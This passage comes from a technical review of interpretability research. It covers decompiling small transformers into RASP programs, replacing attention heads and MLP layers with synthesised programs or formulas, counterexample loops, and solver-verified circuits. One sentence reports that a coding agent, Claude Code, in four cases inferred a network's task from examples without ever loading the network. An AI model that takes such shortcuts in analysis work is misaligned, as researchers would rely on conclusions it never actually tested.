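scores = project(shares, identity)
output = softmax(scores)
```

For example, the input might be the letters o, b, r, o between a start marker and a separator. The first line has no `select`, so all six tokens get equal weight. The share of "o" is 2/6, and "b", "r" and the two markers have 1/6 each. The second line multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000 and ignores the markers, so "o" scores about 3,333, "b" and "r" score about 1,667 each, and the program outputs "o". Huang and colleagues extracted an equivalent three-line program from the four-layer network whose full translation has 16,201,616 lines.

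Another network learned to copy a string in which no token appears twice. Its program has seven lines and uses the same two attention steps as the Transformer Program that completed strings such as "a1b2b2a". The program records the preceding token at every position, then looks for a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token there. At the separator, it looks for a record of the start marker instead. Given 1, 3, 4, 2, it runs as follows.

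| Current token | The program finds the token that follows | Token found | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | the start marker | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | the original 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | the original 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | the original 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | the original 2 | separator | end marker |

In the last row, the separator gets no score, so a small constant in favour of the end marker decides the output. The program also shows why the tokens must be unique. In 1, 3, 1, 4, both 3 and 4 follow a 1, so the program would score them equally.

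Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models. A circuit for the same task would need a connection from every position where the next token might be, and would usually apply to a single input length. The program uses one `aggregate` to handle all those positions and different input lengths.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and 17 formal languages. For each language, the network had to list every symbol that could come next at each position. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that did best on long inputs, and counted it as generalising if it was right on at least 90% of inputs with more than 100 tokens.

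| | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the nine languages are very easy. Three of the programs contain no attention, because the symbols that may come next either depend only on the current symbol or are always the same.

The next table covers some of the harder cases. Whether a network counts as decompiled depends on its match after pruning. The final match is for the version with primitives.

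| Task | Layers in network | Lines in program | Match after pruning | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 4 | 3 | 98% | 100% |
| Copying unique tokens | 2 | 7 | 92% | 94% |
| Sorting | 1 | 5 | 95% | 90% |
| Counting up from one number to another | 2 | 11 | 94% | 86% |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 2 | about 20 | 92% | 80% |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 4 | 7 | 97% | 97% |
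| Brackets nested up to four deep | 1 | 4 | 100% | 99% |

Two of the final programs, which are the versions people read, fall below the 90% threshold, so they are less faithful than the versions that counted as successes. A deeper network doesn't always have a longer program, as the two networks for interleaved votes show.

Short programs and length generalisation clearly go together in these experiments, but neither guarantees the other. Each algorithmic task had ten networks, trained from different random starting points. None of the ten two-layer networks for interleaved votes generalised, yet the method decompiled two of them. All ten networks for copying strings with unique pairs of neighbouring tokens generalised, but the method decompiled only seven.

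### What a failure means

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on networks that don't generalise to the networks themselves, which probably rely on tangled heuristics instead of a short algorithm. When they restored the original layer normalisation and pruned only connections, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. This is some evidence for their interpretation, because it shows that the assumption about layer normalisation was not the only obstacle.

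The five languages that failed despite generalisation are harder to explain this way. One is "no three 0s in a row", from the section on automata. The network was right on every test string, but the method matched fewer than 90% of its outputs once a constant replaced the standard deviation. Another is the language of brackets nested up to three deep. The method succeeded for depths two, four and twelve, so the failure at three probably comes from how that particular network trained. Huang and colleagues point to a theoretical reason for only one of the five failures, which is that C-RASP, a dialect of RASP based on counting, can't express the language.

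Huang and colleagues also examined why six networks had failed the first pruning stage. These networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but poor on the longest ones. When the researchers repeated the stage using only the short inputs, three of the six passed. Those three had failed earlier because the program also had to reproduce their erratic answers on long inputs. The other three still had a match near zero, which fits the idea that these networks use a complicated method even on inputs where it works.

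Gradient descent can miss a short program that exists, so a failed pruning run is also weaker evidence that there is none than a CEGIS loop that searches its whole grammar without finding one.

### Does the network run the program?

The case that the program describes how the network works is stronger here than for programs fitted to outputs. The unpruned program is a rewriting of the network's own calculations, and each line that survives pruning corresponds to a path through particular heads and layers. The method can therefore detect differences in computation that output tests miss. Partway through training, one of the networks that copied strings with unique pairs compared two neighbouring tokens separately and added the scores. Later, it combined three neighbouring tokens in an MLP layer and searched for matching combinations, although it copied almost perfectly at both stages.

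Pruning still shows only that the surviving paths are enough to produce the outputs. The network may also use others. Suppose two heads each compute the letter shares and the network adds their results. If a constant replaces one head, the other still ranks the letters correctly. The penalty on connections favours deleting one of them, so the program would contain one calculation where the network has two. Different sets of connections can also yield the same program. On the task of finding the most frequent letter, ten networks gave seven different sets of surviving connections but only one program.

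Some of the program also comes from the extraction. The constants, refitted MLP operations and primitives are all chosen to match the network's outputs, but they need not match its intermediate steps.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) show that networks can agree on most outputs while running different algorithms. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two count them to detect duplicates. They compiled each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it with the same algorithm. All 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time, so any two would agree on at least 92% of the same inputs. A 90% match between outputs therefore couldn't distinguish sorting from counting. Sun and Toneva could distinguish all six programs by comparing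 the networks' internal vectors, and a similar comparison could test a decompiled program.

Repeated pruning suggests that the choice of $\lambda$ rarely changes the overall account. Huang and colleagues looked at every run that reached a 90% match on 21 networks. For 17 networks, the surviving connections in each run either included all those in the published program or were a subset of them. For ten, every run gave exactly the published program. However, runs that use the same penalty could also share the same mistake.

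### What a 90% match leaves open

The match figures come from random inputs, and no solver or other checker searches for counterexamples. An input counts as a match only if the program and network agree at every scored position, so a 90% match rate is stricter for longer outputs. With 50 output tokens and independent errors, it corresponds to about 99.8% agreement per token. In the most-frequent-letter task, which has a single output, it would allow the program to disagree with the network on one input in ten.

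The reported figures are also somewhat rough. The copying network and its final program both copied almost every test string correctly, so their outputs should match on nearly all of them, but the reported match is 94%. The figures probably come from different inputs or token positions.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because pruning favours programs that leave out exceptions. Removing a connection that matters on only one input in a hundred barely increases the average difference between the predictions, but it lowers the penalty as much as removing any other connection, so its gate will tend to close. If a network followed a simple rule except when a rare token appeared, the method could return the simple rule alone, and that rule would score highly in random testing.

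A counterexample search could look for inputs where the program and the network disagree, and reading the programs gives some places to start. When two letters are tied for most frequent, the program gives them equal scores, while the network probably favours one. In the bracket program, the researchers inferred from sample inputs that a learned function allows another opening bracket while fewer than four are unclosed. The function receives shares instead of counts, so one extra bracket changes its input by about 1/150 in a string of 150 symbols and by 1/10,000 in a string of 10,000. The inferred rule applies at any length, but the function may stop following it when strings are long enough. For short strings, a checker could try every case, as there are only about two million strings of up to 20 brackets. Solvers can also prove agreement for some small transformer circuits, but Huang and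 colleagues didn't combine their method with a solver.

Their largest networks have four layers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its full translation would have about $2 \times 10^{17}$ variables, and pruning would have to remove nearly all of them. Huang and colleagues think that a whole language model probably can't be reduced to a short program, because its training data requires grammar, factual knowledge and much else. They find it more plausible that language models contain short subprograms for particular tasks, as the discovery of induction heads suggests, but they haven't yet tried to extract any.

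## Can language models write programs that replace parts of a larger model?

Huang and colleagues doubted that anyone could reduce a whole language model to a short program. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead take one attention head at a time and ask another language model to write a Python function that attends to the same tokens. They then replace the head's own attention with the function and measure how well the model still works.

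### From attention maps to Python

For a text of $n$ tokens, an attention head produces an $n \times n$ matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. Each row sums to 1. In models such as GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. The program has to compute this matrix from the text alone.

1. Run the model on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and record each head's attention matrices.
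2. Keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and list them in a prompt as pairs of tokens.
3. Ask a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for a function that reproduces the pattern. The function may call standard libraries for arithmetic and grammar.
4. Run the function on real sentences and compare its matrices with the head's.
5. Show the language model the sentences on which the function did best and worst, and ask for a revision.
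6. Keep whichever version does better on sentences held back for this purpose.

Hayes and colleagues did this for all 1,664 heads of four models. It took fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and about $150, or roughly nine cents per head.

The procedure resembles one round of CEGIS, with the language model as the learner, Python as the grammar, and the worst-scoring sentences as the counterexamples. But the checker only samples sentences and never searches for one on which the program and the head disagree. The loop also stops after one revision, and the revised program doesn't have to fit the sentences already seen, so the revision can correct the program on one sentence and break it on another. One program for a head in BERT, an older Google language model, makes tokens attend to themselves although the head doesn't.

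### Measuring the overlap

Attention weights are continuous, so a short program will almost never match them exactly. Hayes and colleagues report intersection over union (IoU), which divides the attention that the two matrices share by the attention that either contains:

$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the program always attends to the first:

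$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The smaller entries add up to $1 + 0 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.6$ and the larger ones to $1 + 0 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4$, so the IoU is about 0.67. The first row inflates the score because the first token can attend only to itself. On the second row alone, the IoU is $0.6/1.4$, or 0.43.

Because every row adds up to 1, the IoU is $(1-d)/(1+d)$ when the program puts a share $d$ of the attention in the wrong place. In the example, $d$ is 0.2. An IoU of 69% means that about 18% of the attention is misplaced, and 79% means about 12%.

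Hayes and colleagues tried every program on every head in the same model and chose the best one for each head. The table compares these programs with the ones originally written for each head. For two models, the paper gives two different averages, the lower of which is in its appendix.

| Model | Heads | Mean IoU of best program | Same, in appendix | Mean IoU of head's own program | Heads whose own program is best |
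|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 61% | 46% | 6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 67% | 28% | 1 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | – | – | – |

BERT did worst. Its tokens can attend in both directions, which allows more complicated patterns.

### Putting the programs into the model

A program with a high overlap can still miss the part of the pattern that matters, so Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads with their best programs, starting with the highest-scoring programs. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 16%, whereas giving 5% of TinyLlama's heads a simple positional pattern raised it by more than 1,000%. Programs with a higher IoU did less damage, with a rank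 correlation above 0.9 in absolute value for every model.

The perplexity test used the same kind of stories as the synthesis. Hayes and colleagues also tested the models on different text, using six multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as science and everyday reasoning. They found no significant loss with up to 30–40% of heads replaced. However, each benchmark had only 200 questions, so each score is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, and the tests could miss a moderate loss.

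As a control, they replaced heads with random programs from the wrong category, for instance using a grammatical pattern for a head that mostly attends to the first token. With a quarter of its heads replaced this way, TinyLlama scored 26% on both science benchmarks, about the same as guessing among four options, so the choice of program matters.

Deleting the heads would be a harder baseline to beat, because a head that attends to the wrong tokens passes misleading information to later layers, while a deleted head passes on nothing. Hayes and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models can do without many of their heads.

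### Are these programs explanations?

In TinyLlama, the program written for a head was the best available for only one of 704 heads. We would expect the same number if the programs were assigned to heads at random. GPT-2 does only slightly better, with six of 144 heads. Near-duplicates could explain some of this, since many programs mostly attend to the first token and the best one may be only slightly ahead, but they can't explain the gap in TinyLlama's averages. A head's own program has an average score of 28%, which means it misplaces more than half of the attention, while the best program misplaces about a fifth.

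The language model was therefore poor at working out what a particular head does from its examples. Most of the fit comes from choosing among hundreds of programs, so the result is better described as a small catalogue of common patterns with heads assigned to them. This catalogue can still be informative. If fifty heads all attend to the first token, one program can correctly describe all fifty. But it doesn't explain how those heads differ, and Hayes and colleagues point out that heads in the same category can behave differently on some tokens.

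Another problem is that the easiest heads to imitate may be the ones that matter least. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, since nothing comes before it. If every text starts with the same marker, a head that always attends there adds the same vector each time, and the model may barely need it. A program can describe such a head accurately, but the replacement test provides no evidence that it does, because the model would have worked just as well with the head removed. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that the small gains they saw on some benchmarks may be a pruning effect. A fairer score would measure how much better the model performs with the program than with the head deleted. This is one of several causal tests that an explanation should pass.

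Even a perfect program would cover only part of an attention head, because it determines which tokens the head attends to, while the head's remaining weights determine what information it copies from them. The programs can also depend on spaCy, a grammar library whose parser is a trained network, so a readable line of code may call a component that nobody has explained.

### Formulas in place of MLP layers

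MLP layers turn one vector into another, so a formula could replace them even though they have no attention matrix to imitate. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents software that records a component's inputs and outputs and fits formulas to them with PySR, the symbolic regression tool that Zhang and colleagues used on the Discrete Transformer.

Tan and colleagues replaced three of the 28 MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each layer has 1,536 inputs and 1,536 outputs, far too many for symbolic regression, which needs exponentially more computation as the number of inputs grows. They therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to compress the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to eight. They then used PySR to fit one formula to each of the eight outputs.

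| Version of the three layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.62 |
| Original layers, compressed inputs and outputs | 13.73 |
| Formulas, compressed inputs and outputs | 13.76 |
| Each layer returns its input unchanged | 17.59 |

The model with formulas processed 8.3% more tokens per second, but its perplexity was 30% higher. Nearly all of that increase came from the compression, and the formulas added only 0.03. Tan and colleagues conclude that the formulas capture what the layers do within the compressed space.

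That conclusion depends on how much of the layers' computation the compression preserves. If the eight output directions carry little that the model needs, even a bad formula would add little to the perplexity. The last row of the table doesn't settle this, because a layer that returns its input adds a rescaled copy of the residual stream back to the stream, which could do more harm than adding nothing. Deleting the layers, or replacing the eight formulas with eight constants, would give a baseline for measuring how much the formulas contribute. The formulas are also hard to read because their variables are directions in the residual stream, not named quantities.

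McCoy (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaces more of the computation. He substitutes a closed-form equation for the entire process that builds a network's internal representation of an input, and finds that the network behaves largely the same. This worked for small networks that manipulate lists and for large language models on arithmetic, logic, code and language. The equation represents a symbolic structure, so it is easier to interpret than a formula in 32 unnamed variables.

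### Correcting language models with counterexamples

Hayes and colleagues suggest more rounds of revision with stronger feedback. The benefit this could bring is clearest in a task with an exact checker. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had language models learn regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, `(ab)*c` describes any number of repetitions of "ab" followed by a "c". The checker builds an automaton for the strings on which the proposed and target expressions differ, so it either returns counterexamples or proves that the two are equivalent.

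On the hardest patterns, with repetitions nested four deep, a model that saw only randomly chosen examples succeeded in 3.2% of runs. Counterexamples raised the success rate to 23.8%. The rate reached 38.1% when the system also sent back proposals that failed to fit earlier counterexamples and asked the model to reflect on its mistakes. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 85.7% of runs with the full system.

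Liu and colleagues also grouped similar counterexamples into a single pattern, so that one entry could stand for "S2#run", "S8#run" and so on. This raised the success rate from 47.6% to 85.7% for repetitions nested two deep. Asking for ten proposals per round and keeping the best didn't help. The target in these experiments was a known expression, but if it were a trained network, the checker would usually have to use sampling or search instead.

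Several groups have built similar loops for explanations in words. Many concern sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *SAGE* (2025) and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describe agents that propose what a feature responds to, test the idea on new text and revise it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that had been explained as detecting third-person singular verbs. Texts written to match that explanation didn't activate the feature, which responds instead to the word "Hates" in film titles.

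Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used counterexamples to challenge other researchers' claims to have found "reasoning features", which are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. Inserting a few characteristic words into ordinary text activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Ma and colleagues then took 248 of the remaining features and had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detects. For up to ten rounds, Gemini wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature and paraphrased real reasoning to avoid activating it. None of the 248 passed this test, and many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down". The result shows that a feature's correlation with reasoning text isn't enough to establish that it detects reasoning, though it doesn't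 rule out that reasoning is spread over many features.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) applies such a loop to circuits. Its agent, HYVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by ablation or activation patching. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times. Khan and colleagues used 84 small transformers that implement known RASP programs, so they could check the answers. The best language models chose the correct role, out of five, for 79% of components and described 83% of the tasks correctly.

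Most failures came from the tests. The stronger models' proposals nearly always followed from their observations, but the experiments often didn't test the whole claim, or the code crashed. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest experiments, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. When Khan and colleagues gave the same task to a general coding agent, Claude Code, without prescribing the steps, it intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases it inferred the network's task from the examples without ever loading the network. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that agents came close to an expert baseline at finding features that respond to a given concept, but lagged behind it at causal intervention.

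### Cheap proposals, expensive checks

Language models can now produce plausible explanations cheaply. In Kundu (2026), *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of small networks directly, and all 193 runs together cost $83. Given the middle layers of language models trained on Python, romanised Japanese or English, it correctly included the main copying head in all 15 runs. But it named English as the training language in all 15, so it was probably guessing from what is common. A fluent answer can combine a real finding with a guess, and only a control, such as the two non-English models, can separate them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) raises the related concern that an agent may recall a published explanation of a famous circuit instead of working it out.

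Trying many programs also makes it more likely that a wrong one passes by chance. This is easy to correct for sampled checks, because the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate programs. To be 99% confident that no program with an error rate above 0.1% passes, a user needs 4,606 samples for one candidate and 18,421 for a million.

No number of candidates makes up for a rare case that the sample lacks. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, had language models write programs to predict simulated systems, such as a cart that stops dead if it hits a wall. In the simpler systems, whenever the sample contained no collision, the resulting program had no usable rule for the wall and still passed the test. When the sample did contain one, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. The sample decided the outcome much more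 than the learner's ability did. (With a two-dimensional obstacle the learner failed too, in all 156 attempts.)

An attention head that behaves differently after one rare token would cause the same trouble, and TinyStories may never contain that token. Finding it takes a search or a proof, and solvers can so far prove things only about small circuits. The compute required depends on the network and the domain, so making programs easier to write doesn't reduce it. A user can save some of it by storing every counterexample and testing new candidates on those first, since an input that refuted one program often refutes many others. Only the candidates that survive then need the slower check.

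## Can a solver prove what a transformer circuit does?

Somani set out to prove claims about transformer circuits that each perform one narrow task, instead of only testing those claims on samples. An SMT solver could take small circuits directly. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, pruning didn't reliably produce circuits that were both compact and exact, so Somani replaced an attention head with a program and verified the modified model.

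### Four properties

Each claim concerns a declared domain $D$ of prompts and a short list $T$ of candidate tokens. When the task is to close a quotation, $T$ contains the single and double quotation marks. Let $d_T(F,x)$ be the candidate that a model or circuit $F$ scores highest on prompt $x$, and let $P$ be the program. $C_E$ is the circuit that keeps a set $E$ of edges (connections between components) and sets every other contribution to zero. Somani checks four properties:

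- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the program make the same choice on every prompt: $\forall x \in D:\; d_T(C_E,x) = P(x)$.
- **Invariance.** Irrelevant differences between prompts, such as the words inside the quotation, don't affect the choice. Whenever two prompts $x$ and $x'$ in $D$ differ only in such ways, $d_T(C_E,x') = d_T(C_E,x)$.
- **Edge necessity.** For every edge, there is a prompt on which deleting that edge changes the choice. In symbols, each $e$ in $E$ has some $x$ in $D$ with $d_T(C_{E\setminus\{e\}},x) \neq d_T(C_E,x)$.
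- **Robustness.** Small changes to the last residual vector, $r_E(x)$, don't affect the choice. If $G_T$ turns that vector into a choice, then $G_T(r_E(x)+\eta) = G_T(r_E(x))$ for every $x \in D$ and every $\eta$ whose entries all lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

Equivalence compares only the candidates' scores, so a circuit can pass even if the model scores some other token higher. Edge necessity tests one edge at a time, so it can miss a group of edges that could be removed together. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with whole components rather than edges. Three components output the bits $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. Deleting any one component breaks the circuit, but deleting both copies of $x_1$ changes nothing.

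Ablation code can also be wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a natural way to "zero out" one head in GPT-2 acts after the model has mixed all the heads' outputs, so it doesn't isolate that head.

A solver can work on an encoding of the circuit itself, on a simpler surrogate that copies the circuit, or on a modified model in which the program replaces an attention head.

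### Encoding small circuits directly

Somani trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens on two tasks: closing a quotation with the matching mark, and closing a square or curly bracket with the matching bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The quote circuit had three edges and the bracket circuit six, and both passed all four checks with $\epsilon = 0.01$. As Somani notes, running the circuits on all 128 inputs would have been enough to establish equivalence. But robustness needs a mathematical argument, because it covers infinitely many vectors.

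The encoding was feasible because the model avoids operations that solvers handle badly. For example, it replaces softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and gives many tokens exactly zero attention. Softmax turns the scores 2, 1.5 and 0 into weights of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Layer normalisation caused more problems. Somani first used a piecewise-linear substitute, but when he retrained the same design, the robustness check returned "unknown" for both tasks. On 64 of the 128 inputs for each task, a small change could move the calculation from one linear piece to another, and the proof method works only within one piece. The check found no actual failures. A model without normalisation passed, and its encoding needed about 66,000 logical statements per edge instead of 113,000.

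Without a final normalisation, a simple formula gives the robustness of each choice. The score of token $t$ is then $u_t^\top r + b_t$, where $r$ is the last residual vector and $u_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed. Suppose the winning token $y$ leads a rival $t$ by a margin $m_t$. Changing each entry of $r$ by at most $\epsilon$ can reduce that lead by at most $\epsilon\|u_y-u_t\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The choice is therefore safe for any change smaller than

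$$\rho = \min_{t \neq y} \frac{m_t}{\|u_y-u_t\|_1}.$$

If the lead is 0.08 and $u_y - u_t = (3,-1)$, for example, this certified radius is $0.08/4 = 0.02$.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The surrogate experiments used circuits derived from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). For that paper, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one calculation over many components.

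Gao and colleagues find a circuit by searching for a small set of neurons and channels that can still perform a task when everything else is fixed at its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary models that predict text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights make sense individually.

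The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output from that position, which determines the type of closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a high average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues used their reading of this circuit to find inputs that the model gets wrong. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment raise the average, so the model closes a flat list with two brackets. A long nested list lowers the average by spreading the signal over more text, so the model closes it with only one.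 Long nested lists also cause this error in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models.

A small, readable circuit can also misdescribe the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results and then pruned a model for the nonsense task of following male names with "is" and female names with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people, and the examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. Many of the resulting circuits gave wrong answers when both people had the same gender, as they would if they chose the pronoun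 opposite to the second person's gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it must have used another method.

Drori set pruned components to zero instead of to their averages and suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. Somani's experiments on the GPT-2-sized model also use zeros. A solver could prove that a program matches one of these misleading circuits, but the proof wouldn't apply to how the full model computes its output.

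### A program that fitted every example

*Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), an earlier project by Somani, aims to turn sparse circuits into short Python programs.

1. Take a pruned circuit and a domain of short sequences, typically of five to ten tokens from a small vocabulary.
2. Train a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to make the same choice as the circuit on every sequence in the domain.
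3. Search a set of templates, such as counters, toggles and small state machines, for a program that fits the examples.
4. Ask an SMT solver for a sequence on which the program and the surrogate differ.

This is close to CEGIS, with the template search as the learner and the solver as the checker. For the bracket circuit, the solver proved that a compact program is equivalent to the surrogate. For the quote circuit, the program matched the circuit on every example used to choose it, but the solver found the counterexample [!, ", !]. On that input, the program output a double quotation mark, while the circuit and the surrogate output a single one.

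The program's answer looks sensible, since the only quotation mark in the input is double. The circuit apparently gets this odd input wrong, and a program that explains the circuit has to reproduce the mistake. Somani concludes that the counterexample rules out the restricted family of programs in the search, though a program outside it could still be right. He suggests using such counterexamples to decide what to add to the language, for instance a new variable.

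However, the solver adds little in this design. To confirm that the surrogate matches the circuit on the whole domain, someone has to run the circuit on every sequence in it. They could run the program on the same sequences and compare its answers with the circuit's, without a surrogate or a solver. On a domain too large to list, the solver could still compare the program with the surrogate, but the surrogate could only be checked against the circuit on a sample of sequences.

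### Looking for an exact circuit in a larger model

Somani then trained a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads, using sparsemax and a piecewise-linear activation function. Over 5,000 further training steps, he replaced the standard deviations in all 25 layer normalisations with constants, which neighbouring weights could then absorb. Huang and colleagues had assumed that such a replacement was harmless when they decompiled transformers. Somani's model could adapt to the change as it trained, and its loss rose by only 0.0087.

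Somani next searched for circuits for the two tasks by pruning. The first attempt looked perfect, but its 128 prompts turned out to be 16 prompts repeated eight times. Somani then ran three rounds, each ending with a test on prompts that had not been used to choose the circuit. After each test, Somani added its prompts to the development set for the next round.

| Round | Development prompts | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
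|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The rounds resemble a counterexample loop that uses sampling as the checker. In such a loop, the bracket circuit's growth is a bad sign. By round C it had 340 edges and included all 144 heads, so it was exact but hardly simpler than the model. The quote circuit still had only 17 edges but missed one prompt.

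Both tasks require finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so the difference between the circuits can't come from the difficulty of the algorithm. Somani attributes it to how this particular model distributes the two behaviours among its parts.

Even if pruning had found an exact circuit, attention would have been hard for the solver to handle, because it multiplies unknowns together and each vector in this model's residual stream has 768 entries.

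### Putting a program inside the model

A program head avoids the hardest of these products. Its attention pattern comes from a short program that uses only the tokens and their positions, such as one that attends to the most recent opening quotation mark. The head still uses learned weights to read information from the chosen position and write it to the residual stream, but these steps are linear for any given prompt.

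Somani replaced two heads from the quote circuit, 7.11 (head 11 in layer 7) and 9.0, with programs. The modified model made 23 errors on 1,280 prompts, so it needed some retraining. Hayes and colleagues had also replaced attention heads with programs, but they accepted an approximate match, while Somani sought an exact one.

Retraining the whole model repaired its answers without making it depend on the programs, even in the 8,000-parameter transformer. When Somani penalised this small model for working without the programs, the calculation moved to another head. The circuit relied on programs alone only after he penalised that too and replaced the extra head with a program. Similar penalties failed in the larger model. After retraining, it chose the right mark on every prompt, even with both program heads removed.

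An audit showed that most of this bypass existed before any programs were installed. Removing heads 7.11 and 9.0 from the original model left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, so a backup route already covered 98% of the prompts. Retraining only extended it to the other 24.

The solution was to freeze every weight outside the program heads. Removing the heads then removes everything that training has changed. If $L_H$ stands for removing the program heads, then

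$$L_H(M_{\text{after training}})(x) = L_H(M_{\text{before training}})(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Training therefore can't create a new bypass or improve the old one. To show that the other weights stayed fixed, Somani recorded their hashes (short codes that change if the data change) before and after training.

Training only two numbers, which scale the output of each program head, was enough to get all 1,280 answers right. The final version instead retrains the heads' reading and writing weights, because this gave slightly better text prediction. Removing both heads still left 1,256 answers correct, as the equation requires.

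### The verified circuit

A new round of pruning removed head 9.0 and left a chain of three edges. The token embeddings feed the first MLP layer, which feeds program head 7.11, which feeds the scores for the two quotation marks. The chain has the same outline as the quote circuit in the weight-sparse model.

| Property | Result on the 1,280 prompts |
|---|---|
| Equivalence to the program | holds on all 1,280 |
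| Invariance | holds on all 1,280 |
| Edge necessity | deleting any edge changes the choice on 640 |
| Robustness | holds for $\epsilon = 0.01$, with certified radii from 0.0151 to 0.0364 |

All the checks took 66.61 seconds. An earlier encoding took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt, and at that rate the whole domain would take more than a week. The faster method handles one prompt at a time. The tokens fix the program's attention pattern, and exact fractions determine which linear piece of each activation function applies. The circuit then reduces to a pair of exact scores, which leaves the solver nothing to search for, and its measured search time was zero.

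### How much does the proof explain?

The proof covers a model that Somani altered in order to verify it. He doesn't claim that the original attention head follows the program, or that the original model contains a three-edge circuit for the task. The alterations also made the model worse at predicting text. Its final perplexity was 25.6, compared with about 23.0 for an ordinary model trained in the same way. Somani accepts the higher perplexity because attempts to find an exact, compact circuit by pruning had failed. He argues that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify".

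The domain is a list of 1,280 prompts, and Somani used the same prompts for choosing the program, training and final pruning. No prompts were held out, so the result gives no direct evidence about prompts outside the list. Somani also reports a counterexample outside the domain, an artificial input of at most three tokens.

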